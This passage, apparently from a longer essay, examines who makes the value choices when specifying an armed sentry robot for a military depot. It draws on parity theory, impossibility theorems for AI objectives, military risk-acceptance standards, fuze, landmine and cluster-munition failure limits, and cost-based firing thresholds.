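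Chang's examples of commitment are mostly personal, such as choosing a career or someone to marry. A woman who commits to philosophy gives up a lawyer's salary herself, but an official who commits to the fast version puts other people in danger. It is unclear how his act of will could give the villagers a reason to accept his choice. Chang's proposal that machines should hand hard choices to people leaves this question open.

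Choosing between options on a par also requires some consistency over time. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, describes how a series of choices can end badly even though each seems permissible alone. Suppose the army turns down the improved slow version and buys the fast one. At the next review the maker offers the plain slow version, without floodlights, and the army switches. It now has a worse robot than the one it turned down, which could not happen if all the options had been equally good. Chang concludes that the first decision rules out the second, although the army could have bought the plain slow version if it had never made the first. Broome would let the army change its mind, provided it disowned the earlier decision. On either view, the army needs a record of what it chose before and why, which a list of thresholds alone would not provide.

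### Cycles of principles

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley had a different reason for thinking that no formula could settle such choices. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), he argued that people paid too much attention to driverless cars that must choose whom to hit, because a car that foresees a crash accurately enough to choose can almost always avoid it. He was more concerned about systems built to make decisions about lives, and he listed autonomous weapons first. These weapons may have to trade off the lives of soldiers and civilians on both sides, and of enemies who have surrendered.

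He starts from theorems in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people at different levels of well-being. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved one of them from four principles. It can be illustrated with invented welfare scores and four populations:

- P has 1,000 people at 100.
- Q has the same 1,000 people at 101, and a million more at 1.
- R has 1,001,000 people, all at 2.
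- S has 1,001,000 people, all at 3.

Q is at least as good as P, because it makes the original people better off and adds only lives worth living. R is at least as good as Q, because it replaces great inequality with equality and most people gain. S is better than R, because everyone in it is better off. But P is at least as good as S, on the principle that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Together, these judgements imply that S is better than itself.

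In a complete ranking, any two outcomes are either ordered or tied, and the order never runs in a circle, so no complete ranking can satisfy all four principles. An objective function gives every outcome a number for a machine to maximise. This always produces a complete ranking, so an objective function must violate at least one of the principles. The conflict arises even though every person's welfare in the example has an exact score, so Eckersley's argument would hold even if all values were commensurable.

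He suggests making the machine uncertain. It could hold several complete rankings and assign a probability to each, so that a principle fails only with some probability. Let the cycle have *n* steps, one for each principle, and let *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ be the principles' probabilities of failing. Every ranking breaks at least one principle, so these probabilities must add up to at least 1:

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ ≥ 1

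The probabilities that each of the *n* principles fails add up to at least 1. If all of them were below 1/*n*, the sum would be below 1, so at least one principle fails with probability 1/*n* or more. Eckersley reaches the same bound by a longer calculation. For the four populations, the bound is one quarter.

A cycle with *n* = 3 could come up at the depot. Suppose three designs have these places on three counts, where 1 is best:

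| Design | Villagers' safety | Soldiers' safety | Defence of the supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The army adopts the rule that a design is better if it wins on two counts out of three. X then beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. Suppose a machine assigns a probability of 90 percent to each of the first two verdicts. Both are then true with a probability of at least 80 percent. Whenever both are true, X ranks above Z, so the third verdict is false with a probability of at least 80 percent. The machine does best to assign a probability of one third to each of the orders X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Each order contradicts exactly one verdict, so each verdict is false with a probability of one third, and no other set of probabilities can bring all three below that.

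Eckersley also considers a machine that may answer "cannot say". It would have to give that answer for at least two of the three comparisons in the cycle, because if X definitely beats Y and Y definitely beats Z, then X definitely beats Z. The machine must still do something when it has no answer. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a person and choosing at random, but he considers none of them ideal. For an armed guard, doing nothing means holding fire, which protects a lost villager but endangers the sentries if the figure is a raider.

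These results apply less directly to weapons than Eckersley's introduction suggests. The theorems he uses compare populations of different sizes, and the example above needs a million extra people. The depot robot may kill someone, but its decisions don't determine how many people come to exist. Eckersley only conjectures that almost any competing goals, including freedom, knowledge and fairness, would lead to similar trouble. He suspects that the known theorems concern well-being because economists have been modelling it for over a century, and he points out that research on fairness has begun to produce impossibility theorems too. The depot cycle is not an equivalent result for weapons, because it depends on the two-out-of-three rule. That rule ignores how much better one design is than another, so an army could give it up much more easily than Arrhenius's principles.

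### What optimisation leaves out

Parity causes a separate problem for machine learning. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, observes that training requires an objective function that reduces performance to one number. Any two numbers are either equal or one is greater. If the slow and fast versions both score 7.0, and floodlights raise the slow version to 7.1, the improved slow version ranks above the fast one, which contradicts the panel's judgement in step 3.

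The philosopher Joshua Gert proposed giving each option a range of numbers and counting one option as better than another only if its lowest number is above the other's highest. Suppose the slow version runs from 5 to 9 and the fast version from 4 to 10. The ranges overlap, so neither is better, as the panel thought. But the improved slow version, from 5.1 to 9.1, also overlaps with the plain one, so under Gert's rule the floodlights do not count as an improvement. Chang argues that, under certain assumptions, the only rule for ranges that allows for parity is one that counts an option as better if neither end of its range is lower and at least one end is higher. She comes to doubt this rule as well, because of an example about mixing fruit juices.

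An argument from 2025 extends the criticism to agents that pursue several objectives at once. Engineers mostly build them in one of two ways. In scalarised optimisation, they weight each objective and add up the results, which again reduces them to a single number. In Pareto optimisation, they discard an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The slow and fast versions would both survive this test, as would a third that saved one more soldier a century than the fast version but killed fifty more villagers a year. Anyone on the panel would reject the third version immediately, but the method doesn't rank it against the other two. People can recognise which choices are hard and think them through, but according to the 2025 argument, current agents can't do either.

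This limit applies to two common methods, not to every possible machine. Engineers could program a partial ranking of the kind Eckersley describes, in which the third version loses and the slow and fast versions remain unranked against each other. But they would first have to decide which comparisons were easy and which were hard.

### Vagueness in what "safe" means

People who agree about how a robot performs may still disagree about whether it is safe. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, argue that discussions of AI safety are vague in a way that mathematics alone cannot fix. They use the old puzzle in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, and no single removal seems to stop it being a heap. Similarly, a robot that wrongly shoots one harmless visitor in ten is clearly unsafe, and many people might call it safe at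 one in a hundred million, but no particular rate in between seems to mark the change.

Dobbe and colleagues describe three ways of understanding such a boundary. Some people think a true boundary exists but we do not know where it is, and they might try to find it by studying what people prefer. Others think human values are too varied for any single definition, and they tend to support the right of those affected to refuse a system outright, as the villagers might refuse any armed robot. A third group thinks "safe" means whatever a community agrees it means. The army and the village could then have different boundaries without either being mistaken.

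The three researchers find all of these views incomplete. They want developers to give everyone affected by a system a way to object, from the first design decisions until the system is in use. They also adapt Chang's account of parity, which she developed for a single person, to groups with different interests and unequal power, and argue that hard choices are political for such groups.

A term can be vague without involving a dispute about values. For example, a specification can define "night" as starting thirty minutes after sunset, and nobody will object. An arbitrary line becomes contentious when moving it shifts danger from one group to another, as changing a limit on wrongful shootings may do.

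### Specifications made of limits

Defenders of the separation claim have a good reply to much of this: a specification does not have to rank every design, because it can set limits that each design either meets or fails. The army might allow at most ten wrongful shots in 10,000 approaches by harmless visitors, and at most one missed raider in twenty. Each limit has its own unit, so testers never have to weigh wrongful shots against missed raiders. Cycles are not a problem either, because the specification does not need a complete ranking. Many safety engineers already work this way. Dobbe and colleagues quote an account from systems engineering in which safety depends on enforcing constraints, and accidents happen when people enforce them inadequately.

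Some theories of rational choice support the reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen held that a choice is justified if the chosen option is not worse than any other. By that standard, the army could justify buying either version of the robot. Other philosophers think we sometimes need only choose an option that is good enough. Chang rejects Sen's standard for incomparable options, but even she would allow either version if the two are on a par and the army is consistent with its earlier choices.

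Legislators routinely trade very different goods against each other. A town council that lowers the speed limit outside a school gives up some of the drivers' time for the children's safety, without a theory of how to measure one against the other. Eckersley mentions two government bodies that go further and put figures on the value of life. The US Environmental Protection Agency values reductions in risk by what people are willing to pay to avoid similar risks. Britain's National Health Service assigns a value to each year of life it expects to save or lose, adjusted for quality. Eckersley thinks the impossibility theorems apply to both measures. If he is right, public bodies already make decisions with rankings that break at least one plausible principle.

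Engineers can take a legislature's limit as given, as the conditional version of the separation claim supposes.

### Whether limits bring the trade-off back

Somebody still has to choose the limits. A limit of two villagers' deaths in ten years rules out only the fast version, and a limit of two soldiers' deaths rules out only the slow one. If the army imposes both limits, neither version passes, and the army must relax a limit, find a better design or do without the robot. Officials who then raise the limit on soldiers' deaths from two to three have chosen the slow version over the fast one, even if they never compared the two.

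Better engineering can sometimes remove the conflict. Suppose a new camera allowed a version with which one villager and one soldier would die. It would meet both original limits, and on these figures everyone who wants fewer deaths on either side would prefer it to both older versions. The army could choose it without deciding how villagers' lives compare with soldiers'.

Some limits, such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, are not trade-offs, because they apply however much the army would gain. An army can obey an absolute ban like this because it controls whom it sets out to attack, but it cannot control accidents so completely. A limit of zero risk to villagers would rule out every armed robot and every armed sentry, and any higher limit accepts some danger to villagers for the sake of something else. Judgements of proportionality also compare things that have no common unit.

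Leaving out a limit does not avoid the problem. A robot that never fires would satisfy a specification that limits only wrongful shootings, and a robot that fires at everybody would satisfy one that limits only missed raiders.

Still, the officials did not need a complete ranking to choose between the two versions, because they were comparing only two robots for one depot. Next year they might set limits for a mine-clearing vehicle that imply a different balance between soldiers' and villagers' lives. Separate specifications allow that inconsistency, which a single objective function covering both cases would rule out. The people who get less protection may fairly ask for an explanation.

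### Specifications and machines that weigh values

Eckersley and Goodman were mainly concerned with machines whose decisions depend on how they rank outcomes. McCay, who began writing about incommensurability and AI in 2018, raises a similar concern about systems that act increasingly on their own. A weapon that worked out for itself how many passengers' lives would justify stopping two gunmen would be such a machine. Eckersley advises against giving such a weapon a complete ranking of outcomes, and says it should sometimes be uncertain about what is best.

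The depot robot compares a match score with a threshold and does not weigh lives in this way. But the people who trained its software did some weighing, because they had to decide how heavily to penalise mistaking a farmer for a raider compared with missing a real raider. Giving both errors the same penalty would also have been a decision about their relative importance.

People who write a specification may have to make a contested value choice, although Eckersley's theorems do not show that they must contradict themselves. Two feasible designs may endanger different people, and law, orders and shared values may leave open which is better. Whoever then sets a limit that admits only one of them makes a contested value choice. One such case refutes the full claim. The limited claim still holds, because other requirements, such as that the gun must not fire while it is switched off, raise no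 such conflict. The conditional claim fails only if the law and the army's orders leave the design team to set a limit of this kind.

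## Setting how much failure to tolerate

An army that wants an armed robot at the depot has to tolerate some wrongful shootings. The US military rates such risks using the matrix in its safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, and the risk level determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk.

### Who may accept which risk

*DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a Department of Defense instruction on engineering, has the programme manager, who runs the project day to day, accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to a program executive officer, who oversees a group of projects, or to someone of similar rank. High risks go to the acquisition executive in charge of buying for a whole service, such as the army. The department's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* (November 2025) gives new "portfolio acquisition executives" the power to direct programmes, and they may take over the serious risks.

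Serious and high risks also need the agreement of the users' representative, who speaks for the forces that will operate the robot once it enters service. During a trial, the command responsible for the people and equipment at risk takes this role. Nobody in either arrangement speaks for villagers on a public road, although engineers must consider the public when they look for hazards.

The department amended the standard in September 2023 to take more account of civilians. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, traced the amendment to a 2022 action plan, issued when the defense secretary called protecting civilians "a strategic priority as well as a moral imperative". The amended standard defines civilian harm as civilian deaths, injuries and damage from military operations. This is wider than the definition of a mishap, which covers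 only unintentional harm. Programmes must now identify any requirements for reducing civilian harm, and the plan suggested features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. But the changes Hales lists do not include a new severity category or matrix. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A full revision would still need approval from the department's standards council.

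### Two hazards at the depot

Suppose the robot's battery could catch fire while charging beside the stores, when nobody is nearby, and destroy $12 million of fuel and ammunition. Engineers put the chance at one in 2,000 over the robot's ten-year life. A loss of $10 million or more counts as catastrophic. In the Department of Defense's example figures, given in an appendix, a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand counts as remote. A catastrophic, remote mishap is a serious risk, so a program executive officer would have to decide whether to accept it.

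The other hazard is that the software mistakes a harmless visitor for a raider. This too is catastrophic, because it could kill someone, but its probability is harder to place. In the trials described earlier, the robot fired at 6 of every 1,000 harmless visitors. If four such people a year wander up to the fence at night, that makes 40 over the robot's life, and the expected number of wrongful shootings is 40 × 0.006 = 0.24. To get a frequency, the team divides the expected number of mishaps by some measure of exposure. The appendix suggests several, including the life of one item, the number of firings, miles driven and years of service. If the robot patrols round the clock and 300 people a day use the road, the team could choose any of these:

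| Exposure | Wrongful shootings per unit | Probability level | Risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot's life | 0.24 | Frequent | High | Acquisition executive |
| One harmless visitor at the fence | 0.006 | Occasional | High | Acquisition executive |
| One hour of service | 0.0000027 | Remote | Serious | Program executive officer |
| One person passing on the road | 0.00000022 | Improbable | Medium | Programme manager |

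The robot and the expected number of victims are the same in every row, but the decision could go to the army's most senior buyer or stay with the manager whose project is behind schedule.

The verbal definitions in the mandatory part of the standard don't settle the matter. They refer to the life of an item, and a mishap with about a one-in-five chance of happening in that time sounds like "unlikely, but possible", so it is classed as remote and the risk as serious. The department requires programmes to record the numerical definitions they use, so a reviewer could notice that the team had counted everyone who ever walked past and ask why. But she could not determine the right exposure by testing the robot further.

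For software, the department adds a method that initially leaves out probability. It bases the amount of analysis and testing on how severe a mishap could be and how independently the software acts. Software that can kill someone without an operator's decision needs the most analysis and testing. The method does not set how many wrongful shootings the team may accept.

### What the matrix treats as equal

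The battery fire and the death of a farmer fall into the same severity category. The catastrophic category covers any number of deaths, from one up, so a fault that could kill one sentry ranks with an equally likely fault that could kill everyone asleep in the depot. Oddly, the standard does count people in the next category down, where a mishap is critical if it may put at least three people in hospital.

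The $10 million figure is the minimum loss for a band that also includes the loss of a $2 billion submarine, so it doesn't show that the Pentagon values a life at $10 million. The 2012 version of the standard raised that minimum from $1 million, but not because soldiers' lives had become ten times as valuable. The categories are meant to direct officials' attention, and a programme may use a different table with formal approval. Still, officials who rely on the rank alone will treat the fire and the shooting alike, and a team that wants thirty deaths to count for more than one has to add that distinction itself.

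The rest of the matrix contains judgements too. It never ranks a possible death as a low risk, however improbable. It ranks continual scratches and bruises as a medium risk, the same as a one-in-ten-million chance of death. Most of the probability levels cover a factor of ten, but "remote" covers a factor of a thousand. The matrix therefore gives the same rank to a fault that causes a death with one robot in 2,000 and a fault that does so with one in 900,000.

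McAllister and Turner wrote in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E* (2005) that a committee chose these numbers. It jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million because it did not have enough levels to go down in steps of ten. The one-in-a-million figure came from the munitions field and appealed partly because it "seemed unapproachable". It did not come from a calculation of how much risk people ought to bear, though that does not make it a bad figure.

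### Measuring risk and judging safety

In *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), William Lowrance distinguished measuring risk from judging safety, two activities that people often confuse. Measuring risk is the scientific work of finding out how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Judging safety is a matter of values and politics, because a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. On this view, the engineers at the depot can report six wrongful shots per thousand visitors, but they have no special authority to call that safe. The Department of Defense's definition of acceptable risk fits this view, since it leaves the judgement to an official.

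The philosophers Sven Ove Hansson and Niklas Möller argue that measuring risk also involves values. A risk is a risk of something unwanted, so someone has to decide what counts as harm before anyone can measure it. With Martin Peterson, they argued in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006) that safety also depends on how much people know. Suppose one robot made no mistakes in 300 trials and another made none in 30,000. Both have an observed error rate of zero, but few people would call them equally safe. Deciding how much ignorance to accept is partly a value judgment. Möller has compared "safe" to words such as "cruel", which both describe and evaluate.

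Lowrance's distinction still holds, but more narrowly. Given the assumptions about traffic and error rates, each figure in the depot table is a fact, and people can check the arithmetic whatever their views on war. Deciding which figure to show the official involves a value judgment.

A defender of the separation claim can reply that people with different values often want the same limit, even if for different reasons. A general and a pacifist can both want a shell not to explode in storage, the general because the shells are needed and the pacifist out of concern for the people who handle them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such results "incompletely theorized agreements" and thinks much of the law depends on them. Whether people agree has to be checked for each limit, and there are some well-documented cases involving weapons.

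### One in a million before arming

A fuze sets off a munition's explosive and should be unable to do so until it arms. MIL-STD-1316, the US military's fuze design standard, allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that a fuze arms or goes off before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence. The military has kept that figure through successive revisions, including one in 2017. For the period between the munition leaving the launcher and reaching a safe distance, the standard allows at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that the fuze arms too early.

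Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a million by firing shells, because testers would need about three million trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident of it. In general, if *n* trials produce no failures, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures is about 5 percent.

Designers therefore build the figure out of parts. The standard requires at least two independent safety features. In an artillery shell, the shock of firing may release one lock and the shell's spin another. A crate that falls off a truck gets the shock but not the spin. If each lock fails once in a thousand times, and the failures really are independent, both fail together once in a million times:

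0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Engineers disagree about this limit, but their disputes are about facts, such as whether heat or corrosion could make both locks fail at once. Hardly anyone argues that the army should tolerate ten times as many premature explosions, or that it is immoral to tolerate any.

### Mines that destroy themselves

Amended Protocol II to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996, limits how long some anti-personnel mines may stay dangerous. It covers mines scattered from a distance and mines laid by hand outside fenced and monitored areas. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that makes it inert, for example when a battery runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. If exactly 10 percent fail to destroy themselves, the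 back-up may fail in only one in a hundred of those.

In a field of 5,000 scattered mines, up to 500 could still be live after a month and up to five after four months. Whether five is few enough depends on who bears the risk of ploughing the field. Many governments decided that five was too many, and in 1997 they adopted the Ottawa treaty, which bans all anti-personnel mines.

That agreement has since weakened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, left the Ottawa treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. They remain parties to Amended Protocol II, so its limits of 10 percent and one in a thousand, which hardly mattered while they had no such mines, again constrain what they may buy. Their governments had come to fear an invasion more and so gave more weight to the defensive value of mines, although the engineering of mines had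 not changed.

### One bomblet in a hundred

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters bomblets, or submunitions, over a wide area. Some fail to explode and lie in the ground for years, where farmers and children find them. In July 2008, the Department of Defense announced in *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* that by 2018, 99 percent of bomblets would have to explode. It said the requirement was meant to protect civilians. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions* describes the requirement as one officials could not waive.

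Even within the 1 percent limit, a full load of twelve American M26 rockets, which carries 7,728 bomblets, could leave about 77 duds. The limit is a percentage and sets no maximum for a village or a war, so an army that fires twice as many bomblets may leave twice as many duds.

A few weeks before the American announcement, governments meeting in Dublin had adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans the weapons and sets no permitted failure rate. It exempts a few designs that meet criteria such as having fewer than ten bomblets, each of which must seek out a single target and carry electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation devices. Evidence from Lebanon, where Israel used M85 bomblets in 2006, gave one reason to distrust failure rates. The type with a self-destruct device had a claimed failure rate below 1 percent, but Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern, in *M85* (2007),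 estimated that about one in ten had failed there.

By 2017 the US military had been unable to meet the Pentagon's own limit for cluster bombs, a failure rate of 1 percent or less, according to the news report *Pentagon puts off planned ban on use of cluster bombs*. Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017) reports that the deputy defense secretary, Patrick Shanahan, signed a policy on 30 November that year to replace the 2008 one. Under the new policy, the military would keep its existing stocks until it had something better, with no new deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2017) says that commanders may use weapons that fail more than 1 percent of the time "in extreme situations to meet immediate warfighting demands".

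A Pentagon spokesman called keeping the cluster munitions "a hard choice". In Inside Defense's *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions*, he argued that giving them up would have left a gap in the military's capabilities, "risking much greater military and civilian casualties in a conflict". The Pentagon was therefore claiming to protect civilians too, but mostly those who might die in a longer or lost war rather than those who would step on a dud afterward.

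Part of the disagreement is factual. Herby and Gabelnick (2024), in *No, NATO doesn't need to return to failed cluster munitions*, reply that more accurate and reliable weapons have become available since the Cold War. If those weapons can do the same job, the army gives up nothing by dropping the old ones. If they can do only most of it, someone still has to decide how many farmers may lose a leg for the sake of the rest of the job. Senator Welch (2026), in *Statement on Cluster Munitions*, objects that the limit measures only failures, while bomblets that explode as designed threaten everyone within a large radius, soldier or not. Even a failure rate of zero would not reduce that harm.

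American law still forbids the sale or transfer of cluster munitions that fail more than 1 percent of the time, as Welch noted in September 2026. President Biden set that restriction aside in 2023 to send Ukraine artillery shells that the Pentagon said had failure rates of no more than 2.35 percent. The United States keeps a stricter rule for weapons it gives or sells to others than for those it fires itself. The difference is hard to explain by the risk to civilians, since a dud is just as dangerous to the person who finds it in either case.

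Abroad, most members of the convention banning cluster munitions have stayed in it, but in March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counted 124 member countries in September 2026 and called on them to act together against a rise in civilian casualties. The weapons killed or wounded at least 1,063 people in 2025, one of the highest annual totals on record, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Cluster munitions kill, wound over 1,000 globally in 2025* (2026).

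### Why the fuze limit stayed technical

The fuze limit is ten thousand times stricter than the bomblet limit, so leniency cannot explain why it has caused little dispute. A more likely reason is that the army that pays for the second lock also benefits from it. Premature explosions mostly kill the army's own gunners, loaders and storekeepers, so the lock protects its crews as well as its ammunition. The shell still explodes at the target, so the army gains safety without losing military usefulness.

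Tolerating fewer dud bomblets would have required the army to give up weapons it wanted, and many of the people spared would have been foreigners who have no say in its decisions. Hansson has proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A gunner who accepts a one-in-a-million chance that a shell will explode prematurely is plausibly part of such a system, since the same rule protects her from everyone else's shells. It is usually harder to claim that a child who picks up a dud ten years after the war belongs to a system that works to the child's advantage. The case is less clear for villagers who might reply that the bomblets stopped an invader.

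Engineering also affected how much people disagreed. If engineers had invented a cheap bomblet that failed only once in 500 times, the Pentagon would have had no reason to abandon its limit in 2017, and the generals and their critics could have kept agreeing on the limit, though not on the treaty. If the second lock made one shell in five fail to explode, infantry who depended on artillery support would soon demand a looser fuze standard. The 2008 limit looked like a point of agreement for nine years because everyone could hope that designers would meet it before anyone had to give anything up.

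In both cases officials chose the number and engineers worked to it, as the conditional version of the separation claim supposes. The 2017 policy supports that version less well. It allows a new bomblet to exceed the 1 percent limit if, for example, a device makes it inoperable within 15 minutes of arming. But as Verdict's *Cluster Munitions* (2017) points out, the policy does not specify how often such a device may fail. If a team designing one accepts one failure in twenty because one in two hundred would cost too much, it has decided how much danger to leave in someone's field. It could ask the Pentagon for a figure instead, and probably should, but it would then be admitting that its orders were incomplete.

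The depot specification will contain limits of both kinds. A steel stop that keeps the gun from swinging towards the barracks costs little and protects the buyer's own soldiers, so the team can demand a very low failure rate and expect no one to object. The limit on shooting harmless visitors is closer to the bomblet case. Villagers bear most of the risk while the sentries get most of the benefit, and with a given camera and software, tightening the limit means letting more raiders through.

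## Setting how sure the robot must be before it fires

Lowering the required match score adds some figures to those the depot robot may shoot and removes none, so the robot can miss fewer raiders only by risking shooting at more harmless visitors. Raising the required score does the reverse. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025), a mathematical study of programs that sort cases into two classes, concludes that "there is always a trade-off" between false positives and false negatives.

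A better camera or better software can reduce both errors, but the army must still decide where to put the bar. Suppose trials with two cameras gave these results:

| Score needed to fire | Old camera: harmless visitors shot at, per 1,000 | Old camera: raiders missed, per 100 | New camera: harmless visitors shot at, per 1,000 | New camera: raiders missed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 15 | 1 | 5 |
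| 0.90 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

With the old camera and a bar of 0.90, the robot shoots at six harmless visitors per 1,000 and misses five raiders in 100. If the army buys the new camera and raises the bar to 0.95, wrongful shots fall from six to one and the robot misses as many raiders as before. If it lowers the bar to 0.80 instead, the robot misses one raider rather than five, but wrongful shots do not fall. If it keeps the bar at 0.90, both errors fall, but neither falls as far. Engineers can fill in every number in the table without knowing which row the army should choose.

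### The threshold rule

Decision theory offers a rule for choosing. Let *p* be the probability that a target is real, *W* the cost of a wrongful attack, and *M* the cost of a missed one. If the robot fires, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of firing is (1 − *p*)*W*. If it holds fire, the expected cost is *pM*. Firing has the lower expected cost when

(1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*

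*W* < *p*(*W* + *M*)

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

The robot should fire only if the probability that the target is real exceeds the cost of a wrongful attack divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of failing to fire at a real target. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) stated the general principle of choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost in machine learning. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) use the two-action version of this rule to test whether language models make consistent decisions.

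The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so nobody has to put a price on a life. But somebody has to supply that ratio, because the threshold can't be set without it. In one problem from Yamin and colleagues, a model must decide whether to help a student who may drop out of college. The researchers removed the information about how bad it would be to help a student who didn't need it, and added a sentence about how many minutes the help would take. The correct response was then to report a probability, identify the missing information and make no decision. A specification that the robot should fire "only at probable raiders" also omits how bad each error would be.

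The rule also shows what value judgment a given threshold implies. A threshold of 0.9 is right for someone who thinks a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed one, and a threshold of 0.99 is right for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad. A team that copies 0.9 from an earlier product may never have thought about this ratio, but its robot will behave the same as if the team had chosen nine to one on purpose.

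People who believe these harms have no common unit can fairly object that the ratio describes how the team acts, not what it values. Some would reject the comparison altogether because they think nobody may shoot at a person without strong evidence, however much damage a missed raider would do. That view sets a minimum for *p* without any ratio, but it is just as open to dispute.

The formula assumes that correct decisions do no harm, which leaves out bystanders whom a justified shot may hit. It also requires a real probability, and a match score may not be one. Software might give a score of 0.9 to each figure in a group when only half of them are raiders. Engineers can correct this by calibration, which means adjusting the scores until they agree with observed frequencies. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019), a study of electricity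 networks, tested a cost-based threshold on both kinds of score. The threshold reduced risk with calibrated probabilities, but risk stayed high with uncalibrated scores, particularly when one error cost far more than the other.

### Twelve alarms at the gate

Suppose the army learns that raiders may use car bombs and gives the robot a second job at the depot gate. Of every 1,000 vehicles that approach, 2 are hostile. The detector catches 99 percent of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

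- Hostile vehicles flagged: 2 × 0.99 = 1.98
- Harmless vehicles flagged: 998 × 0.01 = 9.98
- Probability that a flagged vehicle is hostile: 1.98 / (1.98 + 9.98) ≈ 0.17

About 2 of every 12 alarms are real. A buyer who hears that the detector is "99 percent accurate" might expect 99 alarms in 100 to be real, but harmless vehicles are so much more common that even 1 percent of them outnumber the hostile ones by five to one. Whether an alarm is enough to justify firing depends on the ratio:

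| A wrongful attack, compared with a missed one | Threshold | May the robot fire on an alarm alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as bad | 0.91 | No |
| Equally bad | 0.50 | No |
| One sixth as bad | 0.14 | Yes |

The detector is the same in every row. An officer can choose the last row without valuing villagers' lives less than soldiers' lives. Suppose a bomb would kill all thirty soldiers in the depot, and a wrongful attack would kill a family of five in their car. Counting every life equally gives a ratio of five to thirty, or one sixth. To get ten to one from the same casualties, someone must count each villager's life as equal to sixty soldiers' lives, or believe that killing innocent people is much worse than failing to prevent deaths.

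New facts can change the answer too. If intelligence reports raise the expected number of hostile vehicles from 2 to 20 in every 1,000, the probability that an alarm is real rises to 0.67. That is high enough to justify firing for someone who thinks the two errors equally bad, but not for someone who thinks a wrongful attack ten times worse. If engineers instead cut false alarms from one harmless vehicle in 100 to one in 10,000, the probability rises to 0.95 even with only 2 hostile vehicles in every 1,000, and all three people would let the robot fire.

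The designers may have an easier way to learn more. The rule compares two actions, but the robot could instead answer an alarm with a flare and wait to see what the driver does. Suppose 90 percent of hostile drivers keep coming after the flare and 5 percent of harmless ones do. For every 1,000 vehicles that approach, the flagged vehicles that keep coming then include about 1.8 hostile ones and 0.5 harmless ones, so the probability that such a vehicle is attacking is 0.78. The main drawback of the flare is the delay, since a car bomb may need only a few seconds to reach the gate. Some disagreement about whether to fire would also remain, because 0.78 lies between the first two thresholds in the table.

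### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether anyone can decide that evidence is strong enough without making a value judgement. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that because evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is good enough, and how good it has to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". For example, people need more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

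Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their scientific work. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone there had consciously asked the question in that form.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* applied the idea to experiments on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers compare cancer rates in dosed and undosed animals, and must decide how large a difference counts as a real effect. A stricter standard makes them more likely to overlook a chemical that causes cancer, but less likely to blame one that does not. Lowering both risks requires a better experiment,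 such as one with more animals, just as the army needs a better camera.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that if accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The probability may be high enough to justify inoculating a pet monkey but too low to justify inoculating a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will mislead either the doctor or the vet, but both can use the probability. A company that sells the same detector for a remote fuel depot and for a checkpoint outside a hospital could make the same argument.

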